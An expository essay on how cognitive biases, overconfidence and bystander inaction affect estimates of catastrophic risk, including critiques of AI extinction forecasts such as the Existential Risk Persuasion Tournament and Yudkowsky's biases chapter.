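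Taken literally, the rule gives strange results. Suppose that members of the public propose 1,000 different ways in which an experiment might destroy the world, and experts put the odds against each at a million to one. If the rule changes those odds to 20 to 1, about 48 of the 1,000 disasters should happen. The rule fails because it applies an error rate from quizzes in which one of two answers had to be true, whereas most claims that an experiment will cause disaster are false, whatever an expert says about them. It is safer to conclude that the expert's number adds little precision, and then to ask how often claims of that kind turn out to be true.

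Yudkowsky makes an exception for estimates based on good data and models. Simple combinatorics can show that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and lotteries would go bankrupt if such calculations were badly wrong. But most calculations about unprecedented disasters require more assumptions than lottery calculations do.

### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to treat such calculations. Suppose that a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors may have made a mistake, so this is really the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

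P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Ord and colleagues supposed that the argument looks very solid, with only a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is still only one in 1,000. This gives

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the figure in the report. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, and making the calculation more precise would not reduce it.

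A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers never need retracting, so the share with flaws would be higher. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong.

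An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's loss of heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because it left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. The Castle Bravo physicists had an adequate theory but left a reaction out of their model. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars probe to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

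Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as a real case. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars, and one analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each of the roughly 30 steps in that analysis had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the stated risk.

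The reasoning did have a gap. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the Earth's survival, like the lack of past human extinctions, is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. The collider had been running for five years by then. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below 10⁻¹² a year, lower than the earlier one, so finding the flaw did not reveal a greater danger.

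The best protection against an error in one argument is a second argument that does not depend on the first. A safety study of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they did not evaporate, they would be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made harmless ones in the Earth. If they could also shed their charge, any kind that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars. All three arguments would have to fail before there was a danger. But it is hard to know whether arguments are independent. Yudkowsky noted that Kelvin had several separate calculations, all of which made the Earth far too young.

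According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the black-hole study, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. When an estimate is that low, practically all the risk comes from the possibility that it is wrong. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, when 6.5 billion people were alive. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent to stay within that limit. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

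They acknowledged that this last probability is the weak point of the method, because nobody knows what it should be. In the first example, setting it at one in ten instead of one in 1,000 raises the overall risk to one in 10,000. Setting it at one in a million lowers the risk to about two in a billion, close to the figure in the original report. A flaw in a proof that something is safe is not itself evidence that it is dangerous, so an evaluator still needs some reason to think the disaster could happen. The formula shows convincingly that an estimate like 10⁻⁹ is overconfident, but it cannot provide a better estimate.

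Ord and colleagues answered the objection that errors could just as well mean the risk is lower than stated by pointing out that an estimate already close to zero has much more room to rise than to fall. For the same reason, doubt about an argument lowers an estimate near 100 per cent and makes little difference to one in the middle. Most published estimates of the risk from AI are between 0.1 and 20 per cent, so the main question is where the numbers come from.

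### A forecast of AI by 2025

Yudkowsky once forecast a 90 per cent chance of AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year. He later called this forecast gibberish, and he disowned it in the biases chapter, long before the period ended, because he could no longer see how he had arrived at such precise numbers. He had made the same kind of error as people who give too narrow a range when they estimate egg production.

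The forecast is hard to score even now, because he did not define AI in that passage and people disagree about whether the systems of 2025 would count. A single miss would also prove little, since one in ten well-calibrated 90 per cent forecasts should fail. The forecast was about progress, and no conclusion about danger follows from it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to collect careful forecasts of extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, as well as "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events in areas such as politics and economics. Participants made forecasts, discussed them, and could earn money by being accurate and by persuading one another.

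The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Estimates also varied widely within each group. Among the AI experts, a quarter gave 12 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that neither side materially changed the other's views through discussion. They also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. This could mean that people make bolder claims when nobody will be able to check them soon, or equally that these people expect the danger to come late.

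The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent. In a follow-up, they asked for the answer in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, which has a lifetime chance of 1 in 300,000. The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million.

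With eight billion people alive, the first pair of answers implies 400 million expected deaths in one case and about 530 deaths in the other. Someone answering in percentages may treat 1 per cent as the smallest sensible number, while someone who has just read about lightning has much smaller numbers in mind. Because the follow-up changed both the format and the examples, we cannot tell which mattered more. The lower figure is not necessarily right, since the examples were anchors too. But the gap between the answers makes surveys of the public almost useless as evidence of how likely extinction is. Experts who already had a number in mind may be less easily moved, and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, but nobody gave the two groups the same test.

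### What the forecasters got wrong

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. AI had advanced faster than most participants expected. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three rows cover standard tests for language models.

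| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same advances in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so the failures were not independent. Anyone who underestimated those advances would have missed on every row. The error was still large, and in the opposite direction to Yudkowsky's old forecast.

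The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and much more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air. The domain experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on both, though they had been more accurate on AI. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and in AI this happened to be right.

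Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not beat extending the trend. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

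The institute had hoped to use people's accuracy on short-term forecasts to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found no meaningful correlation between a person's short-term accuracy and their estimate of extinction risk.

### Are the numbers worth having?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that governments should disregard such estimates. They described three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI closely enough. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory. This works fairly well for asteroids, because physics connects the frequency of small impacts to that of large ones, but there is no such theory for technology and government. The third is to rely on the forecaster's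 own judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

They argued that a good record would not help here, because it is almost no evidence of how someone handles very small probabilities. They imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never reports less than 1 per cent, even for an event with a one in a million chance. They asked how many forecasts it would take to see which of them was better.

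If the floor is ε, it affects only a fraction ε of the events, and on those it costs the second forecaster about ε in the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. The average loss is therefore about ε². Chance variation in the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, N, so the loss becomes visible when

1/√N ≈ ε², or N ≈ 1/ε⁴

For a floor of 1 per cent, N is about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. Nobody will ever make that many forecasts, so a forecaster could overstate tiny risks by a factor of 10,000 without anyone ever noticing. Understating risks is easier to catch, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Unsure forecasters therefore have a reason to estimate high.

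Narayanan and Kapoor gave other reasons to suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Later forecasters may also anchor on the tournament's published medians, and their forecasts would then agree more closely without any new evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately left out reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI development should bear the burden of proof. Where the burden of proof lies does not show that the risk is small. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that uncertainty affects both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions would probably increase it, as they also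 claimed.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough numbers with the example of the *Challenger* launch. The engineers who warned about the O-rings also had no large statistical trials to rely on, yet someone still had to decide whether to launch. When a decision is unavoidable, doing nothing is an option with its own risks. But the engineers did have earlier flights to learn from and an understanding of how rubber behaves in the cold, so their judgement rested on much more evidence than a forecast of extinction does.

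Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively against relying on individual figures. A policy that makes sense at 3 per cent but not at 0.38 per cent has very little to support it. Their argument is weaker if it means that officials should act as if they had no estimate, because any decision about AI implies some view of how large the risk is. Officials can at least prefer measures that are worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, as Narayanan and Kapoor also recommended.

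They also thought that anyone who had to choose between the two groups should trust the superforecasters, because trained forecasters had done better than specialists in earlier research. The accuracy check published the following year does not support this preference on AI, where the specialists had been less surprised.

### Errors about progress and errors about danger

Narayanan and Kapoor did not object to forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores, which people can check within a few years. But a milestone may mean less than it seems to. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. They thought such performance implied very little about what AI would do in the world.

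Since participants in the tournament underestimated AI progress, it is tempting to conclude that they underestimated the danger too. A simple formula shows how far this goes. Ignoring extinction caused by weaker systems,

P(AI causes extinction by 2100) = P(very powerful AI by 2100) × P(extinction, given such AI)

Faster progress is a reason to raise the first probability, which cannot go above 100 per cent. A forecaster who had put it at 50 per cent can at most double their estimate of extinction by raising it. Raising it could bring the median superforecaster's estimate from 0.38 per cent to the experts' 3 per cent only if it had started below 13 per cent. Most of the disagreement is therefore likely to be about the second probability, which test scores do not measure.

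The two probabilities are partly linked. If powerful AI arrives sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it, which may make extinction more likely once it exists. But faster progress could also alarm governments into acting earlier. Someone surprised by the Olympiad result therefore has good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but needs an argument about control, not just speed, to conclude that it is more dangerous.

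## Selective scrutiny and the warning against accusing others

Yudkowsky put his section on overconfidence after the one on confirmation bias so that readers would see a warning first. He warned that learning about biases makes people worse at changing their minds if they look for biases only in those who disagree with them. He called the research on overconfidence "dangerous knowledge" because it is so tempting to use against an opponent who sounds too sure.

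### The 2-4-6 task

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already thinks. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes the standard experiment. Wason told 29 psychology students in London that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was that the numbers had to be in increasing order.

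Most students thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers going up by two. They tried sets like 8-10-12, heard that these fitted, and announced the wrong rule. Only six of the 29 were right first time. Those six had tried eight sets on average, including many that broke the rule they had in mind, while those who got it wrong had tried fewer than four.

The biases chapter does not mention that the 21 per cent counts only first answers. Wason told the students who answered wrongly that they were wrong and let them carry on, and some then found the rule. But about half the time, the next set a student tried still fitted the rule Wason had just said was wrong, and three students announced the same rule again in different words.

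Yudkowsky concluded that people try to confirm their ideas instead of refuting them. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, had already given a kinder explanation. They argued that people use a "positive test strategy", testing cases where they expect the answer to be yes. In the 2-4-6 task, this strategy can never expose the student's mistake, because every set that goes up by two also fits the true rule, which is that the numbers go up. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the student's rule would have been too broad, and only a positive test such as 1-3-5 could have exposed the mistake.

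Positive tests are especially useful for rare things. Imagine 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease, and a theory of its cause that picks out 100 people, 50 of them correctly. Examining someone the theory picks out has a one in two chance of finding a healthy person, which shows that the theory is wrong. Examining one of the other 9,900 has only a 1 in 198 chance of finding one of the 50 missed cases. In general, if a theory picks out about as many cases as there really are,

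(chance that a positive test finds an error) ÷ (chance that a negative test does) ≈ (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

where *p* is the share of all cases that have the property, here 1 per cent. Disasters are rare too, so someone with a theory about which technologies cause them does well to start with technologies that fit it.

People also did much better at the task when Tweney and colleagues (1980) called each set of numbers either DAX or MED, instead of saying that it did or did not fit the rule. People then looked for a DAX rule and a MED rule, although they used even fewer negative tests. The 2-4-6 task therefore shows that a useful strategy can fail badly on a problem it doesn't suit, but it is weak evidence that people want to avoid being proved wrong.

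### Unwelcome evidence

People who care about the answer are also prone to disconfirmation bias, or motivated scepticism. Yudkowsky quoted Thomas Gilovich's formulation, in which people ask whether the evidence compels them to accept an unwelcome conclusion, but only whether it allows them to accept a welcome one.

Suppose that ten studies examine whether a technology is safe. Five say yes and five say no, and each should double the odds of its own conclusion. Someone who starts at even odds and weighs all ten fairly should end at even odds. But someone who hopes the technology is safe may search the five worrying studies for flaws, dismiss three of them, and accept the five reassuring ones without a search. The odds of safety then become

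2⁵ ÷ 2² = 8 to 1, or 89 per cent

Someone with the opposite hope could reach 8 to 1 against safety from the same ten studies. A more skilful critic, who found reasons to dismiss four studies instead of three, would reach 16 to 1. The flaws they found could all be real, since most studies have some, but they were wrong to look for them only in the studies whose results they disliked.

Readers of a risk assessment can rarely tell whether its authors looked a little harder for mistakes in the equations that pointed towards danger. Yudkowsky borrowed the term "trusted system" from computer security, where it means a system that can cause a failure if it turns out to be untrustworthy. People who rely on a paper that calls a catastrophe impossible are trusting its authors in this sense. Stopping every project as soon as someone suggests a catastrophe would not help, because scientists would then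 stop making such suggestions. Yudkowsky admitted he did not know how to solve this problem.

He also thought the prospect of extinction is so unpleasant that people look harder for reasons to doubt it than for reasons to believe it. That is plausible, but the opposite bias is also possible, because someone who has spent a career warning about a danger may not welcome good news about it.

### Are better-informed people more biased?

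*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) tested six hypotheses in two experiments on students in New York State, with 126 in the first and 136 in the second. The topics were gun control and affirmative action. The students chose which arguments to read from a list that showed who had made each one, and rated the strength of other arguments. The researchers repeatedly asked them to be even-handed.

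| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| People rate arguments for their own side as stronger | Yes, mainly among students with more political knowledge or stronger views |
| They spend more time and effort attacking opposing arguments | They spent one or two seconds longer on these, and most of their comments were hostile |
| They choose to read their own side | Yes. The best-informed third chose it 70 to 75 per cent of the time |
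| Reading both sides makes their views more extreme | Yes among the best informed, those with the strongest views and those who had shown the most bias |
| People with stronger views are more biased | Mixed |
| People who know more about politics are more biased | Yes in most tests |

Yudkowsky, who cited a version from 2000, wrote that the experiments confirmed all six. The published results are more mixed. The average difference in reading time fell just short of statistical significance. Knowledge clearly affected how biased students were in rating arguments about affirmative action, but in the first experiment on gun control, the least-informed third were about as biased as the best-informed third, with only about 20 students in each group.

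The sixth hypothesis matters most for the biases chapter, but it was about knowledge of politics, which the researchers measured with questions such as how large a majority Congress needs to override a veto. They did not test whether people who know about biases are more biased, so Yudkowsky was extrapolating.

Taber and Lodge also acknowledged that some of this scepticism might be rational, especially when new information comes from political opponents. For example, suppose someone is 95 per cent sure of a theory, and one study in ten is flawed and no better than a coin toss, while the rest find the truth. A study that contradicts the theory then has a 53 per cent chance of being flawed, compared with about 6 per cent for one that supports it, so it makes sense to check the contradictory study more carefully. But that study should lower the person's confidence from 95 to 50 per cent even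 before the check, and further if the check finds no flaw. People who look for flaws, find none and keep their old confidence are biased.

Later research has cast doubt on attitude polarisation, the finding that balanced evidence makes people's views more extreme. The best-known earlier study, by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), asked people whether their views on the death penalty had become more extreme, but did not measure those views before and after. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments and found no sign that unwelcome information strengthened people's existing views, even in conditions that should have favoured this effect. In all three, people's views moved in the direction of the information. The corrections in the article's *Errata* do not change this result.

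Arguments may need to be hostile to polarise people. *Confronting core issues* used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against the positions that each participant cared about most, and found polarisation only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. This fits Taber and Lodge's earlier result, because they had taken their arguments from political campaign groups, believing that milder ones would not provoke enough feeling.

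People who revise their beliefs in the right direction may still revise them too little. If both sides shift by the same amount in that direction, they remain just as far apart. But it now seems unusual for people to shift in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence, which is the outcome Yudkowsky feared.

Kahan and colleagues (2017) reported a related effect called motivated numeracy. They gave people a table of results that suggested the wrong answer at a quick glance. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did best. When it was about gun control, they did much better if the right answer suited their politics. Replications have had mixed results. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, found no such link in a large, randomly drawn American sample. According to *Where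 is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, the 2023 study took account of concerns about the earlier replications.

It is therefore doubtful that knowledge and skill generally make people more biased. They may just not protect people from bias, which is a weaker claim but still uncomfortable for experts.

### The final caution

Yudkowsky imagined a reader objecting that Taber and Lodge had merely found what they expected, and so had shown confirmation bias themselves. He replied that, if so, he had harmed this reader by teaching them another bias to accuse people of. Someone who checks only unwelcome arguments for errors reasons worse with every new kind of error they learn to spot. In the example of the ten studies, the critic who could dismiss a fourth study ended up further from the right answer. The warning does not depend on the disputed finding that well-informed people are more biased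 on average.

But the imagined reader had a point, because polarisation turned out to be harder to find than Taber and Lodge's results suggested. Researchers learned this by running larger experiments, and an accusation of bias could not have shown it.

In the section "A final caution", Yudkowsky argued that anyone who thinks an opponent has made a psychological error should first refute the opponent's important errors of fact. If there are none, he argued, the psychology hardly matters. He gave the example of a novel in which an asteroid destroys civilisation. A reader might call the novel apocalyptic and say its author can't cope with a complex technological society. That may be fair criticism of a novel, but to estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth, one has to study astronomy and the historical record.

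He also advised people to centre their analyses on testable claims about the world. Psychology is tempting because it lets people join arguments without technical expertise. Some accusations of bias lead back to the facts more readily than others. A critic who alleges the conjunction fallacy naturally goes on to list the details that make a story less probable, and the other side can argue about each one, whereas calling a forecast a symptom of anxiety gives the forecaster nothing to check.

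Finally, Yudkowsky warned that every true idea that makes people uncomfortable will seem to match at least one psychological error. With a list as long as his, this is close to a mathematical certainty. Suppose that each of ten biases has a 20 per cent chance of seeming to fit any given true claim, and a 30 per cent chance of seeming to fit a false one. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one bias fits is

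true claim: 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent

false claim: 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 per cent

Finding a match therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is false by only about 1.09. Critics can also use the catalogue against either side of the same argument, blaming a high estimate of extinction risk on vivid films and a low one on the lack of any extinction to remember.

### The 2007 post and the bias blind spot

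In April 2007, Yudkowsky repeated the warning in a blog post, *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, with examples from his own life. He once told his mother that experts who say they are 99 per cent sure are right only about 70 per cent of the time. When he hastily added that she should apply this to herself as well, she replied that it was great and that she was going to use it all the time.

Another acquaintance learned about overconfidence and decided not to trust experts. He said he preferred to assume that things would continue as before, then made a complicated forecast of his own. The simple assumption was reasonable, and forecasters in the extinction tournament failed to beat it. But he did not apply his new distrust to his own forecast.

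Yudkowsky also told this man how clever people argue themselves out of changing their minds. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of doing this, without pointing to any flaw in the claim. Yudkowsky called this a "Fully General Counterargument", an objection that someone can make to any claim. A reader commenting on a later repost of the essay added that even an untrue accusation of bias can damage an opponent in front of an audience, and that mathematics is much harder to misuse in this way.

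These anecdotes do not show that the people involved reasoned any better before they heard about biases. There is better evidence for the bias blind spot, the tendency to find bias in others more easily than in oneself. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) found that people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American. Some of those who had rated themselves as better than average then read how such ratings can be biased, but still insisted that their own were accurate. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that the blind spot was no smaller in people with greater cognitive ability, and if anything was larger. People who lacked the blind spot were no better at avoiding other biases.

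This makes Yudkowsky's advice hard to follow. He told readers to watch themselves above all, but they are least likely to notice a bias in their own reasoning. If they sincerely look for one and find nothing, that is weak evidence that they are unbiased.

### Does training reduce bias?

Higher stakes do not seem to help much. Yudkowsky wrote that studies commonly find that incentives fail to remove a bias. His example was a 1992 study by Kachelmeier and Shehata, who offered people in China the equivalent of three months' salary. He concluded that people don't become smarter just because the survival of humanity is at stake. They do not make these mistakes on purpose, so they can be more motivated and still not know how to do better.

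Telling people to be fair also does little, as Taber and Lodge found. More specific instructions can work better. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked people to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. This instruction made them more impartial, while a general request to be unbiased did not.

Longer training has had some success. Morewedge and colleagues (2015) found that a single session with a computer game or a video reduced several biases, including confirmation bias and the bias blind spot, and that some of the improvement lasted at least two months. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested the training outside the laboratory by giving graduate students a business case modelled on the decision to launch *Challenger*, without telling them that it was a test of bias. Students who had already been trained were less likely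 to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their first idea. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which solution to the business case was better. Nobody can score estimates of extinction risk in the same way to see whether training improves them.

Other promising methods have failed when retested. Fernbach and colleagues (2013) reported that asking people to explain how a policy works made their political views more moderate, apparently because they noticed how little they knew. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* repeated these experiments with samples of 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants became less sure that they understood the policies, but their views did not become more moderate.

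Yudkowsky also recommended the psychologist Norman Maier's rule that groups should discuss a problem thoroughly before anyone proposes a solution. He argued that people make up their minds sooner than they realise. Griffin and Tversky (1992) asked 24 colleagues who were choosing between two job offers how likely they were to take each one. On average they gave their favourite a 66 per cent chance, but 23 of the 24 went on to choose it. This was a choice about their own lives, so it does not show that people settle as quickly on beliefs about the world.

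Rules like Maier's have the advantage of not requiring people to detect their own bias. Taber and Lodge mentioned two others that scientists use, peer review and double-blind experiments, in which neither the participants nor the researchers dealing with them know who is getting which treatment. A comparable safeguard for a risk assessment would be a second team, with no stake in the answer, that checks the reassuring calculations as carefully as the rest.

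### When a biased cause counts against a belief

A belief may be true even if someone holds it because of a bias. A frightened person may be in danger, and people who want a technology to be safe may be right that it is. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from.

The cause of a belief does matter when the person's word is the evidence. By Bayes' rule,

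new odds of X = old odds of X × P(person says X, if X is true) ÷ P(person says X, if X is false)

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a laboratory is unsafe (odds of 1 to 4). An inspector then reports that it is unsafe. If he condemns 80 per cent of unsafe laboratories and 10 per cent of safe ones, the odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The official later learns that the inspector dislikes this kind of research and condemns 80 per cent of safe laboratories too. His report is therefore no evidence either way, so the estimate should return to 20 per cent but not fall below it.

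If the inspector also hands over photographs of a cracked seal, the official can judge the crack without trusting the inspector's opinion. The inspector's dislike still matters somewhat, because he may have left out evidence that the laboratory had already dealt with the crack. If ten inspectors share that dislike, their agreement adds little evidence. The same reasoning applies to one's own beliefs. People who realise they accepted a conclusion because they wanted it to be true should believe what the remaining evidence supports, which may still be the same conclusion.

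In the example, the official knew how often this inspector condemned safe laboratories. Critics of a forecast about an unprecedented danger seldom have a record like that for the forecaster. They usually have only experiments showing that people in general make a certain error, which give some reason to suspect the forecaster but apply equally to the critic.

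## Bystander inaction and waiting for others to act on AI

The last error in the biases chapter is bystander apathy, or the bystander effect, which affects people who might judge and act well alone. People are less likely to respond to an emergency when others are present. The social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané began to study this after Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in 1964. Perpetrator Studies Network's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (2019) repeats the well-known claim that 38 neighbours watched the murder without intervening. Later investigators found that newspapers had greatly exaggerated this, but Darley and Latané's experiments do not depend on it.

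### Smoke and a seizure

In one experiment, students were filling in a questionnaire when smoke began to enter the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported it. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38 per cent of the groups. Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10 per cent reported it.

The 38 per cent means three groups out of eight. Darley and Latané's paper, which a reader quotes in the comments on *Beyond fire alarms*, compares this with what three independent people would do. If each had a 75 per cent chance of reporting the smoke, the chance that at least one would do so is

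1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98 per cent

For the figure to be 38 per cent instead, each student's chance would have to fall to about 15 per cent. The sample is small, at eight groups, but the gap is very large.

In another experiment, students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about college life. The other voices were recordings, and one of the speakers seemed to have an epileptic seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85 per cent of the students who thought nobody else was listening went for help, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening too.

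Yudkowsky described this as five bystanders helping 31 per cent of the time, and wrote that larger numbers of people are less likely to act "not only individually but also collectively". But each session had only one real bystander. If five real people had each had a 31 per cent chance of helping, and had decided independently, the chance that someone helped would have been

1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84 per cent

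which is almost the same as with one bystander. Of these two experiments, only the one with smoke shows a group doing worse than a person alone.

### Two explanations

Psychologists usually explain the bystander effect by two mechanisms. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which people believe there is an emergency but expect someone else to deal with it. This fits the seizure experiment well, because the students could not see or hear how the other listeners reacted. The effect shrinks or disappears when people believe the victim depends on them in particular. The psychologist Robert Cialdini therefore advises anyone who needs help in a crowd to pick out one person and ask them.

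In pluralistic ignorance, people who are unsure whether there is an emergency look to see how others are reacting. The others are doing the same while trying to appear calm, so everyone takes everyone else's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Only pluralistic ignorance explains why people stay in a room that is filling with smoke. Someone who believes the building is on fire has a reason to leave, even if someone else might report it. Diffusion of responsibility could explain why they don't raise the alarm, but not why they carry on with a questionnaire. The students who failed to report the smoke said they had decided it was not a fire. According to the original paper, they suggested it was steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly.

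Bystanders make a mistake when they count one another's calm as independent evidence that there is no danger. Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance of a fire, and that people who have checked are twice as likely to look calm if there is no fire as if there is one. If two calm neighbours had each checked independently, the student should lower the chance to 20%. But if both are only waiting for somebody else to react, they would look calm either way, and the chance should stay at 50%.

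A third process is fear of embarrassment, which EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists separately as audience inhibition. It differs from pluralistic ignorance because a person can be sure there is a fire and still not want to be the first to stand up. The smoke experiment cannot easily separate the two, since embarrassed students might also have convinced themselves that there was no fire.

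### Later evidence

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. As a rough conversion, this would lower a 75 per cent chance of helping to about 63 per cent. If three people each had a 63 per cent chance of helping and acted independently, at least one would help 95 per cent of the time. A bystander effect of average size would therefore not make a group less likely to respond than one person.

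The effect was also weaker in dangerous emergencies. Fischer and colleagues suggested that people recognise these faster and more clearly. If so, the finding is less reassuring about AI, where experts dispute whether the danger exists, than about an obvious danger such as a fire.

Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and South Africa. In about nine out of ten, at least one bystander did something to help, and this was more likely when more people were present. The finding contradicts the claim that larger groups generally fail to help, but each person could still be less likely to help in a crowd, even though the crowd as a whole was more likely to produce a helper. A street fight is also much easier to recognise as an emergency than an unexplained vapour, so the footage provides little evidence about pluralistic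 ignorance.

### "Why aren't more people doing something?"

When people asked Yudkowsky why so few others act on existential risks, he replied in part that everyone is looking around to see whether others react while trying to appear calm. Anyone who waits to learn why others aren't responding may therefore be contributing to the inaction.

This is a good reason not to treat the public's inaction as strong evidence of safety, since most people have never looked into the question. But it is no reason to believe in the danger, because the same reply would work for an imaginary risk, which people would be just as calm about.

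The reply is also weaker when applied to specialists who have studied a risk and decided to work on something else, because they have, in effect, checked the danger for themselves. Specialists can influence one another too, but a critic would need some evidence that they relied on their colleagues' reactions instead of their own assessment before dismissing their judgement as bystander apathy.

### What a fire alarm does

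Yudkowsky discussed the smoke-filled room experiment again in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Some people argued that AGI was too far away for anyone to do useful safety work yet. Yudkowsky thought this committed them to waiting for a later event that would show everyone it was time to start, and he argued that no such event would come.

He wrote that smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, because most alarms are false. Yet people who stay seated in a room filling with smoke will leave when an alarm rings. He concluded that an alarm works mainly by creating common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. People can then leave without looking foolish.

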